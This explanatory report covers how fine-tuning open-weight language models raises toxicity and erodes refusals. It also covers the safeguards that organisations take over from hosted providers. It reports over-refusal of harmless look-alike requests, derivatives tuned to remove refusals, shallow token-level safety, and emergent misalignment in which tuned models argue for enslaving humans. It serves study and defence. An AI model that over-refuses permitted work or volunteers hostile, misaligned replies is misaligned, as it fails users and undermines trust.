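# Toxicity, harassment and moderation duties when organisations fine-tune open-weight language models

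## What does an organisation take over when it fine-tunes an open-weight model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what comes next. Billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, determine those predictions, and the developer sets them by training the program on examples. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights so that other people can download, run and alter them, and these models are called open-weight. A business can train an open-weight model further on a smaller set of its own examples, which is called fine-tuning or just tuning, and then use the tuned model to answer customers or help staff.

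A downloaded model has usually been trained to be courteous and to decline harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken both even when the organisation doesn't intend it. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a 2024 paper from the non-profit Partnership on AI, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang note that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the intent and on how people carry it out. They also distinguish misuse, such as deliberately removing guardrails, from reckless use by misguided or uninformed people. A company that tunes a support assistant on old chat logs and never tests the result would be an example of reckless use.

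Price is the most obvious reason to tune an open model. Fortune (2026) adds control and privacy, because a firm that runs the model itself has more assurance that its data will not help train a competing product. Some organisations want a model that handles a particular language or trade, which *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) lists among the common uses of a released model. Others want one that writes in the company's own tone. In Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, a marketing executive describes how their firm downloaded two Chinese models, Qwen and Kimi, ran them on its own infrastructure and tuned them on 15 years of e-commerce data.

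Business use of open models is growing from a small base. In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market report by an investor in the AI company Anthropic, open models make up 19 per cent of enterprise usage, up from 11 per cent a year earlier, but only 4 per cent of spending. Fewer firms fine-tune them. A Chinese news account of the same survey, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), puts the share of AI developers who train models further at 10 per cent, up from 6. The best-documented cases come from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second US House committee, whose chairs reported in November. The committees took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Chinese models help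 it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, and Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The chairs are concerned with dependence on China rather than abusive output, but Airbnb's case shows that companies already use altered models in conversations with the public at scale. Such use is still unusual outside highly regulated industries. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found many executives experimenting and few committed.

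### Where a chat model learns to refuse

The first stage is base training. The developer feeds the model trillions of fragments of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next fragment. The resulting base model continues the text it is given. If asked how to reset a password, it may produce three more questions, as a forum page would. It also tends to continue an abusive thread with more abuse, because that is the likely continuation.

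The next stage is instruction tuning, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as supervised fine-tuning in which the model trains on instructions and suitable responses until it responds to a question by answering it. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare candidate replies, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards replies with a high predicted score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative that takes less computation. It skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), developers use this preference stage to steer helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style. A polite tone therefore comes from both the courteous wording of the instruction examples and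 the preferences of the people who compared replies.

Safety training uses the same methods with different examples. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, or ranks a safe reply above an unsafe one. The stage at which a model learns this matters to anyone who fine-tunes it later. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found in *How I Aligned Your Model* that base models are toxic and almost never refuse, that models gain most of their safety during instruction tuning, and that needless refusals increase at the same time.

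Base training has some influence on how well a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers trained copies of one model on a final 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety-related text, then put both through identical later training. In one comparison, the safety-text copy started out refusing slightly less than the web-text copy. DPO on general preference data then lowered the safety-text copy's refusal score from 79.6 to 69.1, while the web-text copy's score fell further and ended lower. Models that refuse at similar rates when downloaded can therefore differ in how well those refusals survive fine-tuning.

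Removing abusive text from the base training data appears to be of limited help. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), research so far suggests that filtering out whole fields of science can build durable safeguards, but filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not.

Many developers publish both a base model and an instruction-tuned version, so an organisation has to choose between them before it trains anything. The base model has almost no refusal behaviour, and the organisation would have to train it to be civil from scratch. The instruction-tuned model comes with the developer's safety training, but this was added late and was comparatively light, and the base model beneath it was trained on some of the worst text on the web. The organisation's own fine-tuning then changes the same weights that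 the safety training adjusted.

### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning works in the same way whoever does it. Each example consists of a prompt x and a wanted reply y. The software reads off the probability that the model gave to each successive fragment of the wanted reply and adds up a penalty, the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the correct next fragment a probability of 0.2, that fragment adds 1.61 to the loss; at 0.6, it adds 0.51. The software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The formula has no term for keeping old behaviour. Refusals and courtesy persist if the new examples include them, or if training happens to change the relevant weights very little.

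Updating every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost by freezing the original weights and training a small added set. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix W, LoRA computes

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The engineer picks a small value for r, the rank. The constant α scales the correction. B normally starts at zero, so W' equals W before training begins. Training changes only A and B.

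A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 parameters each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78 per cent of the original. An engineer could adapt 128 such matrices, four in each of 32 layers, by training only as many parameters as one full matrix contains.

Training a small number of parameters can still change the model's behaviour a lot. BA is a 4096 by 4096 matrix and can alter every entry of W. Its low rank restricts the pattern of the changes but not their size. LoRA is easy to undo if the organisation stores A and B in a separate file, because W stays unchanged and switching the correction off restores the original model within minutes. An organisation that merges the correction into W should keep a copy of the original.

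### Toxicity, harassment, bias and refusal

Toxicity is the degree to which a text is abusive, hateful, threatening or obscene. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier, a second model that gives the text a score from 0 to 1. A reply full of swearing about a jammed printer scores high even though it harms nobody.

Harassment is abusive conduct directed at a particular person or group, and legal definitions differ by country. Whether conduct counts as harassment depends on who is targeted, how often, and the history between the people involved, little of which appears in any one message. If a tuned model drafted twenty courteous notes to a user's former colleague, each mentioning the street where she now lives, a toxicity classifier would probably score every note near zero.

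Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people based on the group they belong to. For example, a model might write reference letters that call men brilliant and women pleasant. Each letter is polite, so the bias is visible only when someone compares many of them.

Refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. It is distinct from low toxicity: "No, and only an idiot would ask" is both a refusal and an insult, while a model that plans a campaign of rumours against a co-worker in polite business English has neither refused nor insulted anyone. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a personnel department's model will not summarise a harassment complaint because the complaint quotes a slur.

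Neuwinger and colleagues measured both unsafe compliance and over-refusal. They sent models 200 harmful English requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, along with translations. They also replaced the harmful words with innocent ones to make look-alikes that a model should answer. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B complied with none of the harmful English requests but refused 31.8 per cent of the look-alikes. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct also complied with none in English and refused only 4.6 per cent of the look-alikes, but it complied with 13.7 per cent of the translated harmful requests. An English test that counted only unsafe compliance would have given both models the same score. The over-refusal figures are probably somewhat too high, since human raters agreed that a look-alike was harmless in only 65 per cent of cases.

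### What a hosted provider does, and who does it afterwards

Customers can also fine-tune some closed models, but the tuned version stays on the provider's servers. According to Srikumar and colleagues, this gives the provider more direct ways to control how the model is used than it has with a downloaded model.

| Safeguard | Tuned and run on a provider's servers | Tuned and run in-house |
|---|---|---|
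| Screening of training data | The provider can inspect uploaded examples and reject them | No outsider looks; the organisation must screen its own data |
| Tests after tuning | The provider can test the tuned model and withhold it | The organisation must choose the tests and run them on each version |
| Filters on input and output | The provider can run them on all traffic | The organisation must install filters and keep them on |
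| Account monitoring | The provider can watch for abuse across customers and close accounts | The developer sees nothing; the organisation can log and suspend its own users |
| Recall or patching | The provider can replace a faulty model for everyone at once | The developer cannot reach the copy; the organisation must find, apply and test a fix |

The hosted column describes what a provider can do, but providers do less in practice. Several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite on breaking a model's safeguards by fine-tuning used hosted tuning services. Providers also filter for their own priorities. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic screens queries for hacking and biological-weapons risks. That screening would not stop a bullying message to a colleague.

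Filters are the easiest of the five to put back. An organisation can add a guard model, which is a separate classifier that checks the tuned model's prompts and replies against a content policy. Casper and colleagues consider such filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model itself. In a company, the engineers have that access, but customers using a chat window on its website cannot reach the weights or the filter. The company therefore has roughly the same role towards its users that a hosted provider would have had towards the company.

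An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can only partly replace the provider's monitoring. A provider sees traffic from thousands of customers, so it can notice the same abusive pattern in many accounts, and it can check who its customers are before it serves them. The organisation sees only its own users' traffic.

The developer can no longer recall the model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. Nobody can reliably stop people from using the copies they already hold. If a developer publishes improved weights, an organisation that has tuned the old ones has to tune and test again, because training fitted A and B to the old W and the same correction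 may do something else when added to different weights. IANS reported that DoorDash told the House investigators it could take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, though it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

Patching also requires an organisation to know which models it is running. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27 per cent of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. The model an organisation downloads may also be a derivative, which a third party made by altering another published model. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) counts over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads there are of models that have been altered at least twice. Casper and colleagues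 report that thousands of derivatives were made specifically to disable safeguards. An organisation that picks a derivative for its good scores in French or contract law also takes over any changes the earlier tuner made to which requests the model refuses, and the description on the download page may not mention them.

观察者网 reports that 91 per cent of developers who fine-tune models rely on outside partners, and a company may rent the servers from yet another firm. Srikumar and colleagues point out that a hosting service which runs the model can monitor usage much as an application developer can, and warn that in long chains of firms like this, nobody may take responsibility. The law will assign some of that responsibility. In the European Union, this depends partly on whether a firm counts as a provider or a deployer. Before customers start using the model, the contract needs to name who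 is responsible for the screening, the tests and the filters.

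## Does ordinary fine-tuning make a model more toxic, and by how much?

Fine-tuning usually raises a model's toxicity by a few percentage points, even when the training examples are harmless. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) reports the first systematic measurement, in which five of the six tuned models became more toxic.

The six were small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each one with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers that Databricks released for general use. It covers tasks such as answering questions and summarising text, and has no intentionally toxic content. Training took one pass through the data on one modest graphics card in Google's Colab service, so almost any company could repeat it.

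They then gave every model 2,400 prompts. A thousand were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings from the web. Another thousand came from the same collection but had a severe-toxicity score above 0.75. The remaining 400 concerned race, gender, age and religion, with 100 prompts for each. The models continued each prompt for at most 50 tokens, or about three dozen words. A classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

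| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly | Random prompts only, before and after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 0.5 → 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.2 → 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | not published | 3.5 | 6.6 | 0.8 → 1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not published | 3.9 | 6.4 | 1.2 → 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 2.8 → 2.5 |

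The developers' instruction tuning had lowered toxicity in all four models with a public base version. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and others. Fine-tuning on Dolly reversed most of the improvement in three of the four models. Google's tuning had cut Gemma-2-2B's share of toxic replies from 6.6 per cent to 0.6, and one pass through Dolly raised it to 6.0, an increase from about 14 toxic replies to about 144. Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base model.

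Llama-2-7B is the exception. Its toxic share fell slightly, but Hawkins and colleagues could not distinguish the change from zero. It was also the most toxic of the six chat models at the start. The six ranged from 0.6 to 6.3 per cent before fine-tuning on Dolly and from 5.8 to 8.8 per cent afterwards, so the models that started least toxic tended to worsen most. Possible explanations include forgotten safety training and imitation of the new data.

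Most of the increase came from the prompts that were already abusive. On the severe set, Gemma-2B's rate of toxic replies rose from 1.5 to 14.6 per cent. The random sample is a better guide to an ordinary product, and the changes there are smaller, though they can still matter at scale. If a helpdesk sent 10,000 replies a day and its traffic resembled the random sample, switching from Google's Gemma-2B to the Dolly-tuned version would raise toxic replies from about 50 a day to about 370. Customers' questions are probably milder than sentences from the open web, so the real figures would probably be lower.

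### Derivatives that other people have tuned

Hawkins and colleagues also tested two derivatives of each chat model, twelve in all, chosen from the more downloaded ones on Hugging Face. Seven had toxicity rates within one percentage point of the model they came from, and the other five were more toxic. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B produced toxic text for 2.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 1.1 per cent for the original, and one Phi-3 derivative reached 10.0 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent.

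A derivative's stated purpose was a poor guide to its toxicity. Two of the twelve had been modified to remove refusals. The one made from Llama-2-7B had a toxic share of 10.0 per cent, up from 6.3, but the one made from Gemma-2-2B had only 0.8, up from 0.6. Two others were made from Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 7.2 per cent on the severe prompts. On the same prompts, a version tuned for German scored 5.7 per cent and a version tuned for Chinese scored 10.2. None of the twelve had safety test results in its documentation, so a company choosing among them would have had to run its own tests to learn this.

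The study has limits that affect how far a company can rely on its numbers. It tested replies of only 50 tokens, so it would miss a model that turns abusive in its third paragraph. The classifier detects hatred aimed at groups, such as ethnic or religious ones, so it may miss a reply that calls a customer a moron. Each of the four group subsets has only 100 prompts. If five replies out of 100 are toxic, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 2 to 11 per cent, which makes the results for race or religion too rough to compare. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers tuned each one only once, although repeated runs can give different results.

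The absolute rates also depend heavily on the test. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and found that 39.5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies were toxic. The same model scored 4.1 per cent in the 2024 study. A company can therefore compare its tuned model with the original only if it runs the same test on both.

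### An audit of newer derivatives

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited a newer set of public derivatives as groundwork for a repair patch. Their safety score measures harmful compliance (carrying out a harmful request), not toxicity.

The researchers began with 2,688 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 1,298 had descriptions that passed a keyword filter for terms about tuning and safety. The researchers then used a language model to check those descriptions, and it found a note about safety in only 147. A statement that the tuner had removed refusals counted as a safety note, so some of these notes are warnings rather than reassurances. The researchers chose a varied group of the better-documented models by hand, including some that their makers had deliberately made less safe.

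Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 4.9 points for safety on a 100-point scale. One of the eight is actually Meta's base model, which had no chat training and scored 17.5 points below the instruction-tuned version. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points, much of it due to one model that fell 14.2 points after training on a content-safety dataset from Nvidia. A buyer reading that model's description would not expect it to have become less safe. Another derivative, whose description doesn't mention safety, gained 6.2 points.

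The four Qwen3-1.7B derivatives did not become less safe on average, but individual models changed greatly in both directions. A coding model's safety score fell by 13.5 points, while the score of a model tuned to operate software tools rose by 18.5. The tool-using model's score for answering harmless requests also dropped by almost 30 points because it refused them much more often, so much of its apparent gain in safety may come from a general tendency to refuse.

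Results for larger models were equally mixed. Safety scores rose by an average of 1.4 points for four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by an average of 2.3 for four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B. In the 8B group, a model for solving programming puzzles lost 13.3 points, while one advertised as uncensored scored 3.8 points safer than the original. That last result is hard to believe and may be due to faulty scoring. The researchers scored each reply by majority vote among three language models, and in a check of about 276,000 replies all three agreed only 22 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran every model with a standing instruction to decline unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the damage. The audit is good evidence that derivatives of the same model differ widely, but its averages describe only twenty hand-picked cases, not Hugging Face as a whole.

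### Larger and newer models under controlled training

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of the training data from that of other changes developers make, which an audit of public derivatives cannot do, but few recent experiments measure toxicity. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, scored replies to hate-speech requests. They found that fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset clearly raised toxicity in Mistral-7B but changed it little in Llama-3.2-1B, even though the Llama model complied with more harmful requests. Compliance and toxicity can therefore change separately, and most of the evidence on larger models concerns compliance.

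The most extensive of these experiments is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The main runs used LoRA and only 1,600 training examples each, drawn from one of five harmless datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), Code-Alpaca (programming requests), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They then sent each model 288 harmful requests and used a judge model to classify whether it had complied.

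The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that seven of the models carried out. Each range covers three training runs that differed only in their random seed. Alpaca, which is not in the table, had effects similar to Dolly's.

| Model | Before tuning | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K (maths) | MedQA (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–57.6 | 35.8–42.7 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
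| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–51.7 | 77.4–91.7 | 21.9–25.0 | 22.6–28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 24.7–32.3 | 23.3–33.7 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 9.7–18.1 | 13.9–15.3 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 29.2–47.6 | 6.9–11.8 | 24.3–35.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 11.1–19.1 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 16.3–21.9 | 13.9–16.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |

Both this experiment and the 2024 toxicity study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, which allows a rough comparison. Dolly raised the share of toxic outputs by 3.2 points, from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent. It raised compliance with harmful requests by 33 to 57 points, although Cao and colleagues used about a tenth as many examples. The two tests use different prompts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap makes sense because a harmful reply can be polite. A company that checks its tuned model only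 for rude output could miss most of the increase in harmful compliance.

Larger models also refused fewer harmful requests after tuning. Qwen3-32B complied with 2.1 per cent of harmful requests before tuning and 16 to 22 per cent after tuning on Dolly. That was a lower rate than Qwen3-8B's, but Qwen3-14B did about as well as the 32B model, so results did not improve steadily with size. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports results for models tuned on Dolly, with the harmfulness of their replies scored from 0 to 1. After tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30, Qwen2.5-14B 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.22, all substantially higher than before.

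Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA. After Cao and colleagues fully trained Llama-3.1-8B on the three instruction and coding datasets, it complied with 54 to 84 per cent of the harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B complied with 41 to 71 per cent. They used a lower learning rate for full training, so the method was not the only difference between the runs.

Published medical models are often less safe than the results for maths and medical questions suggest. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, gave II-Medical-8B a safety score of 4.50, against 5.60 for Qwen3-8B, the model it came from. The gap was wider for the 32B pair, at 4.85 against 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with their originals. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while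 Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, so knowing that a dataset is medical is not enough to predict its effect on safety. Training probably explains the difference from the MedQA runs, which used 1,600 exam questions, whereas developers of medical models generally train for longer and on more varied material.

### How far a company can predict the change

Toxicity and harmful compliance rise fairly predictably when the training data resemble Dolly, with varied requests and a helpful answer to each. In the 2024 study, five of six models became more toxic after training on such data. All 63 LoRA runs that trained the seven models in the table above on general instructions or programming requests increased harmful compliance. Many company datasets, such as old support tickets with the staff's replies, have much the same form. Narrow exercises pose less risk to refusals, but the maths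 problems that left six models almost unchanged raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by at least 23 points. Neither toxicity experiment tested narrow exercises, so their effect on toxicity is unknown.

The size of the change is much harder to predict. In those 63 runs, the rise in compliance ranged from about 2 points to 67. The evidence on toxicity comes from only a handful of small models, and it shows that a low starting rate can still rise sharply, since the least toxic model of the six became ten times as toxic. If a derivative's training data are unknown, even the direction of the change is uncertain.

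A short trial run can narrow the range. Cao and colleagues tested some of their models after only 200 training examples. In the runs that ended with clearly weaker refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points by then, and by 22 points by the end of training. In the runs that kept their refusals, it had typically not risen by then. A company could therefore train on a few hundred of its own examples and check for an early rise, but it should expect the finished model to be worse than the trial model.

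## Why can harmless training data weaken a model's safety behaviour?

Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless training examples can weaken a model's refusals, but they still disagree about why. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two harmless instruction datasets. They then sent it 330 requests that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of replies scoring 5 rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent after training on Alpaca and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent after Dolly. For OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose more, from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent after Alpaca.

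Both models weakened most consistently on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, perhaps because the developers' safety data covered these subjects less well. Qi and colleagues suggested that the overall loss of safety might occur because the model forgets its safety training, or because training it to be helpful works against its training to be harmless. Later researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms, several of which overlap.

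### Forgetting

A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, because both depend on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If forgetting is why fine-tuning weakens refusals, the damage should depend on how much the answers in the fine-tuning data differ from those the model would already have written.

Fraser and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuning the same model on its own answers, with five runs for each set. The resulting models complied with far fewer harmful requests than models tuned on the original answers. After one pass through its own Dolly answers, the model was safer than before fine-tuning, and after more passes it was only slightly less safe.

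Both cases used the same training method, so the mechanics of fine-tuning can't explain the damage. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them keeps the loss low and the weight changes small. Fraser and colleagues describe the original answers as human-written, but Alpaca's came from an OpenAI model. The damage therefore seems to come from answers that are unfamiliar to the model, whoever wrote them. A company's old support emails would also be unfamiliar. However, the experiment used one very small model, and it can't show which feature of the original answers causes the damage, because they may differ from the model's own in content, length, tone and layout all at once.

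Refusals also disappear faster than general knowledge. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples, with five passes through them. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.6 to 55.0. With 5,000 examples, the MMLU score fell to 28.0, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, but compliance was 71.2 per cent, no higher than with 100 examples. As in Cao and colleagues' experiments, LoRA did less damage, with compliance at 2.4 per cent after 100 examples and 44.8 per cent after 5,000. Forgetting doesn't explain why refusals disappear first, though it may well describe what happens over a long training run.

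### Safety training that affects only the first few words

One possible reason is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model begin each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. In ordinary writing, instructions seldom follow such an apology, and the base model continued the text accordingly.

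A developer could therefore make a model appear safe by changing little more than its opening words. To find out whether this had happened, the researchers compared the safe model with its base model one token (fragment of text) at a time. At each position t in a reply, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

Dₜ = Σᵥ p_safe(v) log [p_safe(v) / p_base(v)]

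The sum covers every token v that could come next, given the request and the reply so far. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the safe model gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the base model gives it 0.1. The divergence is then 1.76.

In both Llama and Gemma models, the safe model's predictions on harmful answers to the 330 requests differed greatly from the base model's for the first few tokens, but were close to them after that. The researchers tested this directly by starting harmful answers for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which completed more than half of them.

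Ordinary safety training makes this outcome likely. People who write example refusals don't write replies that start by helping and then refuse. Preference training scores the model's own replies, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that this training could penalise.

If safety is this shallow, harmless data could damage it by changing how replies begin. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of conversations and, separately, on database queries. The chat model gave a very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the training examples went straight to the answer. This mismatch caused large weight changes in the first few steps. With the summaries, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5 to 22.1 per cent after ten steps, and was only 25.5 per cent after more than 600. With the queries, the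 share was 13.6 per cent after ten steps and 14.9 per cent at the end.

The fixes tested in the same paper give the idea mixed support. Starting with very small weight changes and increasing them over ten steps, a method that treats every token alike, cut the final rate from 23.4 to 3.8 per cent for the summaries and from 15.4 to 3.3 per cent for the queries. A penalty aimed mainly at the first five tokens, without the gradual start, cut the rate to 2.0 per cent for the queries but barely changed it for the summaries (23.1 per cent). The abrupt start clearly caused much of the harm, but the harm may not be limited to the first few tokens.

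Gemma-1.1-7B's rate barely changed on the same data, rising from 1.8 per cent to 2.0 per cent with the summaries and 2.8 per cent with the queries. The researchers trained Gemma at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama, so its refusals may have been more robust, or they may have held only because each training step changed the weights less.

Developers can extend the effect of safety training beyond the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including well after the opening. Existing models may also detect harm in a reply without changing what they write. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply and examined the model's internal state at that point. The state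 distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction became clearer as the reply grew longer.

### Similarity, format and the route to a refusal

Some harmless datasets weaken a model's safety behaviour much more than others. One proposed reason is that certain harmless examples change the weights in nearly the same way as harmful ones would. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He, Xia and Henderson, who found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical layouts tended to weaken safety most. The explanation is plausible for lists, since numbered steps for clearing a printer jam look much like numbered steps for something dangerous. It is less convincing for mathematics, because fine-tuning on school maths problems left six of seven models about as safe as before in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

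If similarity to harmful examples were the main cause, a company could protect a model's refusals by leaving out the most similar training examples. Guo and colleagues tested a version of this idea. For each Alpaca example, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would move the weights, and compared it with the gradient from harmful examples. They then trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 examples whose gradients were least similar.

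The model still complied with 53 to 55 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 63 to 83 per cent after training on 100 random examples. A second way of ranking the examples gave 62 to 71 per cent, and for one version of the model it was worse than random selection. Similarity affects how much damage is done, but careful selection did not come close to preventing it.

The researchers' own explanation concerns what they call routing. A base model has already learned from the web what harmful material looks like. In their view, safety training mostly connects that recognition to a refusal, and fine-tuning disturbs the connection. To test this, they read the model's internal state after each layer as though it were the last, at the point where the model chooses the first token of its reply. They then calculated a margin:

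m = highest score for a refusal token − highest score for a compliance token

In the safe model, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score in the late layers, which produces a refusal. After training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it. Refusals also became more sensitive to small weight changes. In one part of the final layer, a measure of this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the equivalent measure on science questions.

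Some of the other evidence for routing is weaker than the internal scores. Starting replies with an apology cut harmful replies from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one tuned model and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in another, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a sign that the safety knowledge survived. But an apology had the same effect on the base Llama-2 model, which had no safety training. Ten refusal examples also brought compliance back to zero, but ten might be enough to teach a stock refusal from scratch. The internal scores are also consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness remained detectable inside tuned models as their refusals weakened.

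Routing and shallow safety are closely related, since the margin describes how the model chooses a reply's first token. Helpfulness could also conflict with harmlessness through routing, because each helpful answer in the training data may strengthen the route to compliance. For the same reason, training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can make it refuse other requests less often.

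### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

Training on bad answers can weaken a model's refusals, and it may also lead the model to volunteer hostile or dangerous replies on subjects unrelated to the training data. Researchers call the second effect emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) credits its discovery to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also argued for enslaving humans.

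A leading explanation is that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the web, and that bad examples make the assistant more like the unpleasant ones. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into distinct patterns, or features, and found one they called a "toxic persona" feature. Costa and Vicente report in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and that strengthening it increases misalignment while weakening it reduces misalignment.

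Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on sound advice in the same fields. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for the copies trained on sound advice.

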